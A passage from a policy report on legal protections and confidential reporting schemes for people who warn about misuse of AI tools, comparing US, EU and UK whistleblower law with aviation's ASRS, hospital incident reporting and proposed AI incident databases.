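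### What counts as a protected disclosure

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which Congress strengthened in 2012, covers most civilian federal employees. The definition, which appears in the Federal Circuit's *Rough v. DVA* (2025), requires an employee to reasonably believe that the information shows at least one of these:

- a violation of a law, rule or regulation
- gross mismanagement
- a gross waste of funds
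- an abuse of authority
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

The employee doesn't have to be right, and may tell a supervisor, a reporter or anyone else unless a statute or a classification order forbids it. But the list doesn't include a difference between documented and actual use, so an operator has to show that the difference amounts to something on the list.

Suppose an agency promises human review in its public inventory, and a reviewer reports that colleagues approve each recommendation in ten seconds. If a regulation requires an individual assessment, the quick approvals probably violate it, and the report would be protected. If the promise appears only in the inventory, the reviewer may have to argue gross mismanagement, which requires an error so serious that it is "not debatable among reasonable people". A manager could defend a quick check as a sensible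 way to handle low-risk cases. The Act also doesn't protect disagreements about lawful policy decisions, unless the employee reasonably believes that the decision led to a type of wrongdoing listed in the Act.

Reports of near misses are even harder to protect, because a shortcut that has hurt nobody may not look like a substantial and specific danger. In *Kulkarni v. MSPB* (2025), the Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal of complaints by two VA doctors who gave medical opinions on disability claims. They had complained about colleagues' competence, mismanagement and an unsympathetic approach to veterans. The Board had called the danger they alleged "too remote and speculative". Allegations must be plausible on their face, relevant to the legal issues and more than conclusory.

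Oguntade met that test with an analysis of 716,000 claims. An operator without access to the logs is in a position closer to the doctors' than to Oguntade's, though the comparison isn't exact, since the doctors represented themselves and complained about people rather than software. A caseworker can partly make up for the lack of logs by recording dates, case numbers and the rule each shortcut broke, but taking confidential files home could create a separate legal problem.

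Telling an inspector general, the official who investigates an agency from within, is often safer. In the case behind the Federal Circuit's *Jones v. MSPB* (2026), the Board treated such a report as protected under a separate provision. Under the Board's precedents, a lawful report to an inspector general can be protected even if it doesn't reveal one of the listed wrongs. So the reviewer who might lose protection by telling a supervisor about the ten-second checks could tell the inspector general instead and keep it. The Kulkarnis tried to rely on this wider provision, but the court refused to consider it because they hadn't raised it before the administrative judge.

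Federal employees can also go to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that can require a department to investigate. Its *Whistleblower Disclosure Leads to Improvements in VA Refund Process* (2026) credits one disclosure with changes that benefited hundreds of thousands of veterans. The case does not appear to involve AI, but a federal employee could use the same route to report a similar problem with an AI claims tool.

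These offices are useful only if employees trust them. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including those at the VA and the Pentagon. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Employees still had the legal right to report, though some may reasonably have wondered who would read their reports.

### Time and proof

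An employee who alleges retaliation normally complains to the Office of Special Counsel, then appeals to the Board and finally to a court, as in the Federal Circuit's *Craddock v. DVA* (2026). Oguntade needed more than five years to establish that the Board must hear his case. The Kulkarnis alleged a demotion in July 2017, and the court rejected their appeals in December 2025. Part of that delay came from the Board's lack of a quorum between 2017 and 2022. In the MSPB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the acting chairman describes another surge of appeals, many from people who had lost their jobs in staff cuts, and says it put heavy demands on the Board.

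Federal employees can't always avoid the queue by suing under another law. Bloomberg Government's *VA Employee's Whistleblower Reprisal Claim Barred by Immunity* (2026) reports that an appeals court threw out a suit by a VA worker who had reported fraudulent overtime. The False Claims Act, which deals with fraud against the government, does not let a federal employee sue the government for retaliation.

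Contractors' staff have separate protection. An executive at the medical technology company Olympus said it had fired him for reporting mismanagement of VA contracts. A judge dismissed the claim because the executive had not alleged an objectively reasonable belief in gross mismanagement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Olympus Defeats Retaliation Suit by VA Contracts Whistleblower* (2026). An engineer who warns that an agency is misusing a product could have the same difficulty, particularly if the contract has few terms on how agency staff must use it.

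### Soldiers and intelligence officers

The Military Whistleblower Protection Act forbids reprisals against US service members who make lawful reports to Congress or an inspector general. It also covers reports to the chain of command about violations of law, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority and specific dangers to public safety. A soldier who believes that reviewers approve targets without checking them can therefore report this concern through these channels. But in September 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would curb anonymous and repeat complaints to military inspectors general.

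The Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't cover civilian staff at intelligence agencies. Another statute protects them when they report similar wrongs to designated officials, inspectors general or the congressional intelligence committees. They can't appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, so they rely mainly on inspectors general and officials inside the executive branch.

For classified matters, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 sets out a route to Congress:

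1. The employee takes an "urgent concern" to the inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible.
3. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may contact the committees directly, after giving notice and following instructions on handling secrets.

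An urgent concern can be a serious problem or deficiency in running an intelligence activity that involves classified information, but not a difference of opinion about policy. This category may fit nominal review better than "gross mismanagement" does, because the officer doesn't have to show that the agency broke a rule.

The route can fail when a complaint embarrasses senior officials. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. Congress received the complaint only after a public dispute.

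A complaint to Congress is also a poor way to correct an ordinary error. The analyst who noticed the school in Minab had, at first, only one faulty database entry to report. A complaint might have been appropriate if managers had known that thousands of entries were old and refused to check them.

None of these laws protects an intelligence officer who gives classified information to a reporter. Prosecutors can charge the officer under the Espionage Act, and American courts have not accepted a public-interest defence. The Israeli officers who described Lavender and Unit 8200 had no protection under US law and risked prosecution under Israel's secrecy laws, which helps explain why they stayed anonymous.

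### Laws written for AI developers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its whistleblower section protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

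The report must concern a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as a model escaping its developer's control or helping to make a biological weapon.

The Minab strike killed more than 150 people, but SB 53 would not have protected the analyst, who worked for the government, not an AI developer. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Robodebt's false claims exceeded US$1 billion, but its software was far from being a frontier model. A Cigna doctor or a child welfare screener would also be unprotected, however serious the harm, because neither works for an AI developer.

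SB 53's protections are narrow because the law is meant to regulate a few companies that could cause very large disasters, and because existing laws already cover some ordinary misconduct. California's general whistleblower law protects employees of any company who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a manager, but it does not help much when a dangerous practice is legal.

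The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect employees and independent contractors who report that AI broke federal law, or that an employer failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger from developing, deploying or using AI. The word "using" could extend this protection to some operators. In 2026, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, still described the bill as a proposal.

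The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers' staff and former workers, and employers can't use a secrecy agreement to stop a report. If an employer punishes someone who reported, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. Workers may go straight to a public authority, but they can usually go to the press only if earlier reports produced no proper action, or if they reasonably fear imminent public danger, retaliation or a cover-up.

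The AI Act comes unusually close to making nominal review reportable. Deployers of high-risk systems, which include many used in welfare and policing, must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. However, in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these rules for such uses until as late as December 2027. Until the duties apply, a caseworker cannot report a failure to meet them as a breach of the Act. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

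The UK has no special protection for AI whistleblowers. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers whose reports are in the public interest and reasonably appear to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to health or safety, or certain other wrongs. The Act covers agency workers but excludes the armed forces, MI5, MI6 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Workers can qualify for protection fairly easily when they report to their employer or a designated regulator, but they must meet stricter conditions if they speak to a newspaper.

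### Who may tell whom

The table gives the main protections. They overlap, and a worker's own contract or country can change the answer.

| Worker | Covered for | May speak to | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US soldier | Legal violations, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority, specific dangers | Congress, an inspector general, the chain of command | No protection for classified leaks to the press |
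| US intelligence analyst | Similar wrongs, and "urgent concerns" | Designated officials, an inspector general, the intelligence committees | Little access to outside judges |
| US federal caseworker | The five wrongs in the Whistleblower Protection Act | Almost anyone, if the information is not secret | Unsafe practice that breaks no rule |
| US insurer's doctor | Breaches of some health insurance laws, fraud in public programmes such as Medicare | The employer, federal authorities, often a state attorney general | Hasty review that a plan or law allows |
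| Outsourced moderator in the EU | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, and more under some national laws | The employer, a public authority, sometimes the press | Quotas and labelling errors that break no law |
| AI company engineer in California | Catastrophic risk, if assessing it is part of the job; other violations of law | The attorney general, federal authorities, certain managers | Outside evaluators and the press |

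Many caseworkers are not federal employees. Allegheny County's call screeners come under Pennsylvania's whistleblower law, which protects public employees who report waste, or a breach of a law or code of conduct that is more than technical. The screeners can't rely much on the First Amendment, because the US Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that it does not protect public employees from discipline for what they say as part of their official duties. A memo about a faulty risk score would often be part of a screener's duties.

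Moderators' legal protection depends heavily on where they work. In Ireland, the Protected Disclosures Act covers contractors and agency staff, and it extends to reports of dangers to anyone's health and safety. Isabella Plunkett's evidence about long hours in child abuse queues could plausibly qualify. Daniel Motaung had no comparable general whistleblower law to rely on when he spoke in Kenya. American labour law gives moderators a right to discuss pay and conditions with each other, and in many cases with reporters, but that right doesn't clearly cover a complaint that the software removes the wrong posts.

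### Two disputed dismissals

Sahil Lavingia, a software entrepreneur, worked at the VA for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. In spring 2025 he built an AI tool that marked contracts as "munchable" if the VA might be able to cancel them. ProPublica reported that June that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts, read only about the first 2,500 words of each, and sometimes invented their value.

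Lavingia lost his position after 55 days. In his essay *DOGE Days* (2025), he wrote that the government revoked his access without warning soon after Fast Company published an interview with him. He had told the magazine that he found less waste than he expected. He had also asked Elon Musk for permission to publish his code, and Musk had agreed, so Lavingia had some reason to think openness was acceptable.

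Only Lavingia has explained the dismissal in any detail. A VA spokesman defended the contract review to ProPublica, calling it a "commonsense precedent". An employer could reasonably object to a member of a politically sensitive team discussing the work with a reporter without clearance. Even if the interview caused the dismissal, whistleblower law would probably not help Lavingia, because saying he found the government fairly efficient is not an allegation of wrongdoing. He criticized how others might use the tool after he had left, when he told ProPublica that he would never recommend simply acting on his code's output.

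The second dispute concerns Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, former safety researchers at OpenAI. The company announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired them for a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

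The three reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that the company's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

These accounts are partly compatible, because talking to METR may have been part of Korbak's job while company rules still limited what anyone could share. The messages to METR, the policy at the time and the treatment of others who shared similar material would help settle the matter.

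SB 53 might not protect them, even though they did the kind of work it was written for. METR is neither a government authority nor a manager at OpenAI, so it is not a permitted recipient for a warning sent to it alone. Their claim would be stronger if they had also raised the issue with management and the issue concerned a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act.

None of these four people was a frontline operator. Lavingia built a tool, and the OpenAI researchers studied the safety of the company's models. AIWI's collection of insider cases has a similar slant, with six named people and 16 anonymous reports, mostly about large technology companies. The workers in it who most resemble operators are more than 30 current and former xAI annotators, who told journalists anonymously that the company's chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material.

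Engineers and researchers may find it easier to go public because they often have savings, professional contacts and other job offers. A moderator or caseworker has less to fall back on, so public disputes may give a misleading picture of who faces retaliation.

AIWI found some company-level change after each of the six named cases. This is weak evidence that speaking up usually leads to change, because AIWI chose its 22 cases from more than 70, and well-known ones are more likely to have had an effect. Whistleblowers who win in court can still end up badly off. Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at Tesla, won both of his legal cases and about £10,000, but AIWI reports that he remains unemployed.

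### Secrecy and the right to manage

Governments have good reasons to keep some operators from speaking publicly. If militants learn which phone data a targeting system uses, they can change their phones. A single officer may also misunderstand a practice or unknowingly reveal a source, and nobody can take back a secret once it is published.

These reasons support limits on who may hear a warning, but they don't rule out an independent listener who can keep a secret, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee. If the listener answers to the person under suspicion, an officer may conclude that only a journalist will act. So a government that wants fewer leaks has reason to make its secret channels independent.

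Employers also need room to manage. Employees will disagree about thresholds, staffing and acceptable error rates, and a department can't treat every disagreement as evidence of misconduct. It also needs to test new tools, some of which will fail. One of the judges in Oguntade's case wrote separately that the ruling should not discourage the VA from experimenting to reduce its backlog. The judge added that the agency "appears to have been unresponsive to reasonable attempts" to raise concerns.

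Whistleblower law leaves most of these decisions to managers. The VA could have disagreed with Oguntade's warning and kept the tool running without breaking the Whistleblower Protection Act, which restricts what managers may do to the person who gave the warning.

An agency can still dismiss an employee who has made a disclosure. The MSPB's *Case Report* (2025) summarises *Frericks v. Navy*, in which the removal stood because the agency proved that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. The Board weighs three Carr factors: how strong the evidence for the discipline was, how much motive the officials had to retaliate, and how the agency treated similar employees who had not blown the whistle. FEDmanager's *Federal Circuit* describes a May 2026 decision in another VA case, in which the court let the Board adopt a judge's analysis of those factors.

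The test is fair to employers with good records, but it can be difficult to apply to operators who took part in the practice they report. A reviewer who says that everyone approves cases unread has probably done so too. The agency can't punish the reviewer for the report, but it may be able to punish them for approving cases unread if it treats colleagues who kept quiet the same way. Ordinary whistleblower law gives no general immunity for self-reporting, so the people who know most about nominal review may risk the most by describing it.

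## Confidential reporting in aviation and medicine

Pilots once had the same reason to keep quiet about their mistakes as a reviewer who approves cases without reading them. The United States responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which takes confidential reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

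### Why pilots would not report to their regulator

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance to approach Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots about the incident, but no system existed for passing such details to other airlines.

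The FAA opened its own reporting scheme in spring 1975. Linda Connell, a former ASRS director, told the pilots' association AOPA that the scheme received no reports in six months. Pilots did not want to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, and they had reason to doubt its promises. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an earlier FAA scheme for reporting near collisions, which ran from 1968 to 1971. The FAA withdrew the immunity it had offered, reports fell sharply, and the scheme closed. Many in the industry also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had supplied.

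The airline pilots' union told the FAA that it could not be the agency receiving the reports. NASA took over that role because it had researchers who studied human error and no power to punish anyone, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. Eisenbraun reports a roughly tenfold rise in reports. Reports can't rise tenfold from zero, so either that figure or the claim that the FAA's scheme received none is imprecise, but both suggest that few people would report to the FAA.

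### From a mistake to an alert

The FAA's rules and NASA's descriptions give the following sequence:

1. The reporter completes a form on paper or online. It has a narrative section for what happened and why, and a detachable strip with the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA's staff check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they forward it to the authorities with the name attached.
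3. An analyst with experience in that branch of aviation reads the report and may phone the reporter with questions. In 1979 about 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Staff also delete the names of other people and companies.
5. If the report suggests a hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can investigate and fix it.
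6. Selected reports go into a public database, and a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, prints extracts.

An analyst with questions has to call the reporter before returning the identification strip, because afterwards NASA no longer knows who filed the report. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) records no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all. In February 2026 it received 8,846, about 69% of them from pilots, and issued 36 alerts. Because NASA does not verify the reports, it uses alerts to ask someone to look into a possible hazard. It can't order a change.

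In one early case from the 1970s, controllers at Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet on a moonless night and then gave a heading to fly. The pilot grew worried about the terrain and asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. The pilot's report was the second of its kind, so it pointed to a problem with the procedure, whereas a single report might have looked like one controller's lapse. According to Eisenbraun, NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedures at Las Vegas.

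It is harder to show how much safer ASRS has made flying. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, said the agency already knew about most of the problems ASRS identified. NASA says the system contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight, but acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents that reports prevented.

### Immunity for the person who broke the rule

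William Reynard, who directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996, distinguishes two protections in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. Use immunity means the FAA cannot use a report, or information derived from it, to punish anyone. Transactional immunity means the FAA waives the penalty even if it learned of the violation in another way. Reynard thought a scheme might succeed without the waiver, but not without use immunity.

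Suppose a pilot accidentally flies 500 feet below the assigned altitude and the FAA sees this on radar. The FAA can open a case using the radar data and may find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
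- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip provides that proof.

The waiver originally covered everyone involved in a reported incident. Bond tried to abolish it in 1979. He said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. By the FAA's count, the waiver had blocked 116 actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. Congressman John Burton replied that about 28% of the blocked actions had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. The two sides compromised on a waiver that protects only the person who files the report.

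Reporting to ASRS continued after the waiver was narrowed. ASRS had been receiving more than 5,000 reports a year, and in March 1996 alone it received 2,568, according to NASA (1996). The narrower waiver was evidently enough to keep pilots reporting, although this doesn't show that they would have kept reporting without one.

The same reasoning applies to someone who skips a required review. Suppose there is a 5% chance that managers will discover this from the logs. A signed report without protection makes discovery certain. With use immunity, the risk stays at about 5%, so reporting adds no risk for the reviewer but brings no personal benefit either. With a waiver, the reviewer escapes punishment even if managers find the shortcut in the logs, which gives a self-interested person a reason to report. The ban on derived evidence also matters because a report might prompt the agency to examine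 everyone's timestamps, including the reporter's.

However, the aviation waiver would probably not cover this reviewer, because it applies only to inadvertent violations. AOPA's *NASA's potentially complicating caveat* warns pilots about this condition. A pilot can drift off altitude without noticing, but a caseworker who approves a file without opening it usually knows they are doing so. A scheme for AI operators would have to cover some deliberate shortcuts, at least those that quotas or instructions had made routine.

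That strengthens Bond's objection that "freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another". A careless reviewer could file a report just to escape punishment. An agency could do as the FAA does and waive the penalty but keep the finding. It could then reopen the unread cases without disciplining the person who reported them. But it would need the case numbers, and in a small office these could identify the reviewer. ASRS rarely has this problem because most of its reports concern flights that landed safely, so no injured person is waiting for a remedy.

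### Hospitals have protection but still miss harm

In American medicine, legal protection has not been enough to make reporting work. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send reports to patient safety organisations, which analyse them for lessons. Patients who sue generally cannot obtain this material, and a hospital may not punish an employee for reporting to one of these organisations in good faith. The Act does not require hospitals to take part.

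The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice measured how much patient harm hospitals' systems fail to record. It drew a random sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, and doctors searched their medical records for harm caused by care. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their systems contained those events.

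| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| When patients left hospital | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Harm events that hospitals answered about | 293 | 266 |
| Systems that counted | Incident reporting | Incident reporting or other surveillance |
| Confirmed as captured | 14% | 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |

The inspector general considers this an improvement, but it doesn't show that staff became more willing to report. In HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), nurses and other staff reported all 40 captured events. In the later sample, hospitals found most captured events by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

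In the 2012 study, the severity of an event made little difference to whether staff reported it. They had reported only two of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability. They had reported every patient fall, but only one of 17 events related to catheters. A fall happens at a definite moment and hospitals train staff to report it, whereas an infection from a catheter develops over days and can look like an ordinary complication.

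Hospital administrators said reports were missing mainly because staff had not recognised events as reportable. They thought this was true of 62% of all the events, often because there was no obvious error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were events of a kind that staff usually reported, and administrators suspected that staff had been too busy this time or had assumed a colleague would do it. In 2025 the most common explanation was again that staff had not considered the event to be harm, which was the case for 46% of the missed events. For another 18%, recording such events was not standard practice at the hospital.

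Those explanations came through the hospitals, and administrators may not know, or want to admit, that staff fear blame. Sue Evans and colleagues surveyed 773 doctors and nurses in South Australia for a 2006 study. Respondents most often chose a lack of feedback as a barrier to reporting, with about 58% of doctors and 62% of nurses agreeing that it discouraged them. Reynard had expected this in aviation, where ASRS returned each strip with a letter of thanks, new forms and the latest newsletter.

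The American hospitals gave staff little evidence that reporting was worthwhile. Of the 40 events reported in the 2012 study, 28 led to an investigation and five led to a policy change. Of the 48 captured events for which the follow-up had enough information, hospitals had investigated 17.

Hospitals also failed to pass on harm events they had captured. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) identified 15 that they had to report to federal or state authorities, of which they had reported five. Some staff had misunderstood the reporting criteria, a problem that can undermine mandatory reporting as well as voluntary schemes.

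### What a report count measures

The number of reports depends on how often an event happens, what share of events people report, and how many reports each event produces. Suppose reviewers at an agency approve 1,000 cases in a month without reading them and report 2% of these, or 20 cases. The agency then cuts workloads and promises immunity. The next month, the reviewers approve 600 cases without reading them and report 10%, or 60 cases. Reports have tripled, although the practice has fallen by 40%. A manager who treats the number of reports as a measure of failure would penalize the reviewers even though they had improved.

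Aviation figures are just as ambiguous. ASRS received more than three times as many reports in February 2026 as in March 1996, but flying did not necessarily become more dangerous. There are more flights, online forms are easier to send, and the FAA lets airlines forward copies of reports from their internal systems. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* describes accidents as declining over the past 20 years. The foundation's programme received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in 2025, so counting reports would overstate the number of events by 43%.

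A fall in reports is also hard to interpret. When the foundation's numbers dropped during 2025, it suggested several encouraging reasons, including safer flying and better training, but cautioned that employees might be participating less. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, thought lower participation could be the more likely explanation because ASRS was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month.

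Measuring how often something happens requires a random sample, such as the medical records that HHS OIG searched. That search also showed which kinds of harm the reports missed. An agency could check a random sample of AI-assisted decisions in the same way.

### What carries over to AI

Pilots belong to an established profession with a strong union, which negotiated the terms of the scheme. The agency that licenses them also grants the waiver, and they can send reports to a body that has no power over them. They also share the danger, since a pilot who ignores a hazard may die in a resulting crash.

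Most AI operators have none of these advantages. A content moderator or benefits caseworker usually needs no licence and has most reason to fear their manager. An independent agency could promise to keep such a worker's name secret, but it could not stop a private employer from firing them. Kaiser's advice nurses have a profession, a licence and a union, but a waiver from the body that licenses them would not protect their performance scores.

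Railways offer a closer model for AI. NASA also works with the Federal Railroad Administration to run the Confidential Close Call Reporting System for railway workers. Railways that join agree not to discipline employees over qualifying events, so the promise comes from the employer as well as the regulator. An AI deployer could sign a similar agreement. The deployers with the most to hide would be the least likely to volunteer, but a government could make joining a condition of its contracts.

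Even that agreement would achieve little if the employer had ordered the practice. Cigna's own records already showed that its doctors were signing denials in batches, so reporting this to the company would have told it nothing new. Such a report is a complaint, and it needs a recipient who can investigate the employer. ASRS is poorly suited to this because its analysts are not allowed to check a report with other people, and nobody can go back to the witness once the identification strip has been returned. A worker with that kind of complaint needs whistleblower law more than a confidential safety scheme.

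AI operators may also fail to notice errors. Pilots can usually see that they have left their assigned altitude, but a caseworker may never learn that a risk score was wrong. AI operators are more like hospital staff, who missed many harms because the harms looked like normal care. It could help if operators were asked on a reporting form about practices they can observe, such as approving a case without opening the file, rather than whether the AI made a mistake.

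### Proposals to copy aviation

Public catalogues of AI incidents depend mainly on news coverage, which rarely includes near misses. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub for the US. It would be modelled partly on ASRS, which collects accounts of what people did, and partly on the public list of known software flaws, which describes products. A hub modelled mainly on the list of flaws might record that a tool gave a wrong answer but miss that nobody was checking its answers.

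*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) host the database because NIST is not a regulator and already runs a database of software vulnerabilities. ARI also expects NIST's good relations with industry, including a consortium of nearly 300 companies, to encourage reporting. Those relations may encourage companies to report, but an operator with a complaint about one of the companies could reasonably see them as a reason not to.

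A 2026 article in Independent Australia proposed that Australia's AI Safety Institute run a public register of near misses. Local councils and small organisations, which can't afford large teams to test AI, could use it to see which suppliers' claims and working arrangements deserve closer scrutiny.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, a pilot compares a 2026 proposal for AI with ASRS and objects to plans to publish findings "subject to safety considerations" without settling whose safety counts. A company might treat damage to its reputation as a safety reason to withhold findings. ASRS keeps the reporter's identity secret but makes its database and newsletter public. Armed forces could not publish reports about targeting this way, although a body with security clearance might share the lessons between units.

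Other critics think overly broad reporting requirements would increase costs and lawsuits, according to *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database*. A voluntary scheme is cheaper for companies, but it does not remove the legal risk, because a company that ignored a warning looks worse in court. ASRS limits the risk to reporters by deleting names, and the 2005 hospital law limits it for hospitals by keeping some reports out of court. Under the hospital law, however, an injured patient may be unable to see a report that would help prove their case.

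The volume of reports is another difficulty. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025) that a reporting system for AI must align the incentives of those involved and scale efficiently. ASRS staff screen every report, which is feasible at 10,000 a month. A single chatbot could produce more wrong answers than that in a day, so an AI scheme would need either a narrow definition of what to report or some way to group similar reports. The hospital studies suggest that a narrow definition would cause people to overlook harm.

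In aviation, voluntary reporting through ASRS operates alongside existing duties to report and accident investigators with separate powers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) accordingly considers thresholds for mandatory reporting as well as voluntary channels, and compares regulators with other agencies as recipients of reports.

Another 2026 proposal, called SAFE, would require organisations to preserve nine kinds of evidence after an incident involving an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with some independence. More than 120 organisations support it, according to TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*. The evidence includes the instructions the agent received, the tools it used and any human approvals. TinyFish, a software company, warns that institutions can fail to see an incident if the required evidence is missing.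 Even complete evidence could miss nominal review, where someone approves an action without reading what they were asked to check, because only the approval would be recorded.

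## Incident rules for AI and a design that would catch misuse in practice

The EU and California already require companies to report some AI incidents, and Australia plans to. Most of these rules apply only once someone has suffered harm or a model has malfunctioned, and the duty to report usually falls on the company that built the system. None of them requires a report simply because staff have stopped using a system as its documents describe.

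| Rule | What triggers a report | Who files, and with whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident linked to a high-risk system | The supplier, with a national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | A serious incident, or a risk from use that follows the instructions | The deployer, with the supplier and the authority | Immediately for an incident; "without undue delay" for a risk |
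| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | The developer, with the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| US federal cybersecurity rules | A breach of an agency's computer systems | The agency, with the federal cybersecurity agency | One hour |
| OECD reporting framework | An AI incident or hazard | Nobody has to file | None |
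| Australia's plans | Undecided | Probably AI companies, with the government | Undecided |

### The EU AI Act

The Act calls the supplier of an AI system its provider, and requires it to report a "serious incident". DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
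- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Nominal review could fall under the clause on fundamental rights. If officers approve every fraud flag without reading it and the flags single out one ethnic group, the result may be unlawful discrimination. The word "indirectly" allows for a human cause. But the supplier has to file the report, and it may not know how officers use its product.

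Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the supplier must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate. Before telling the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the causes. These rules are sensible for a faulty product, and the Commission's draft guidance also focuses on faults. The examples in Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour.

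The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' duties, including one that can apply before any harm occurs. A deployer must warn the supplier and the authority, and stop using the system, if it has reason to think that use "in accordance with the instructions" may create a risk. By its wording, this duty does not cover danger that arises because staff ignore the instructions. A deployer that ignores them breaks the Act, but the article does not require it to report itself.

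Neither duty has much effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the Commission's proposed postponement law in July, on the ground that late technical standards and slow national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Under the amended dates, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, deployers' duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare, policing and migration, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

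The supplier's reporting duty under Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment did not defer it. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment did defer the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Suppliers can therefore argue that they have nothing to report until December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) adds that the Commission had not published its final guidance by July, almost a year after the legal deadline, and that several member states had not yet appointed supervisory authorities.

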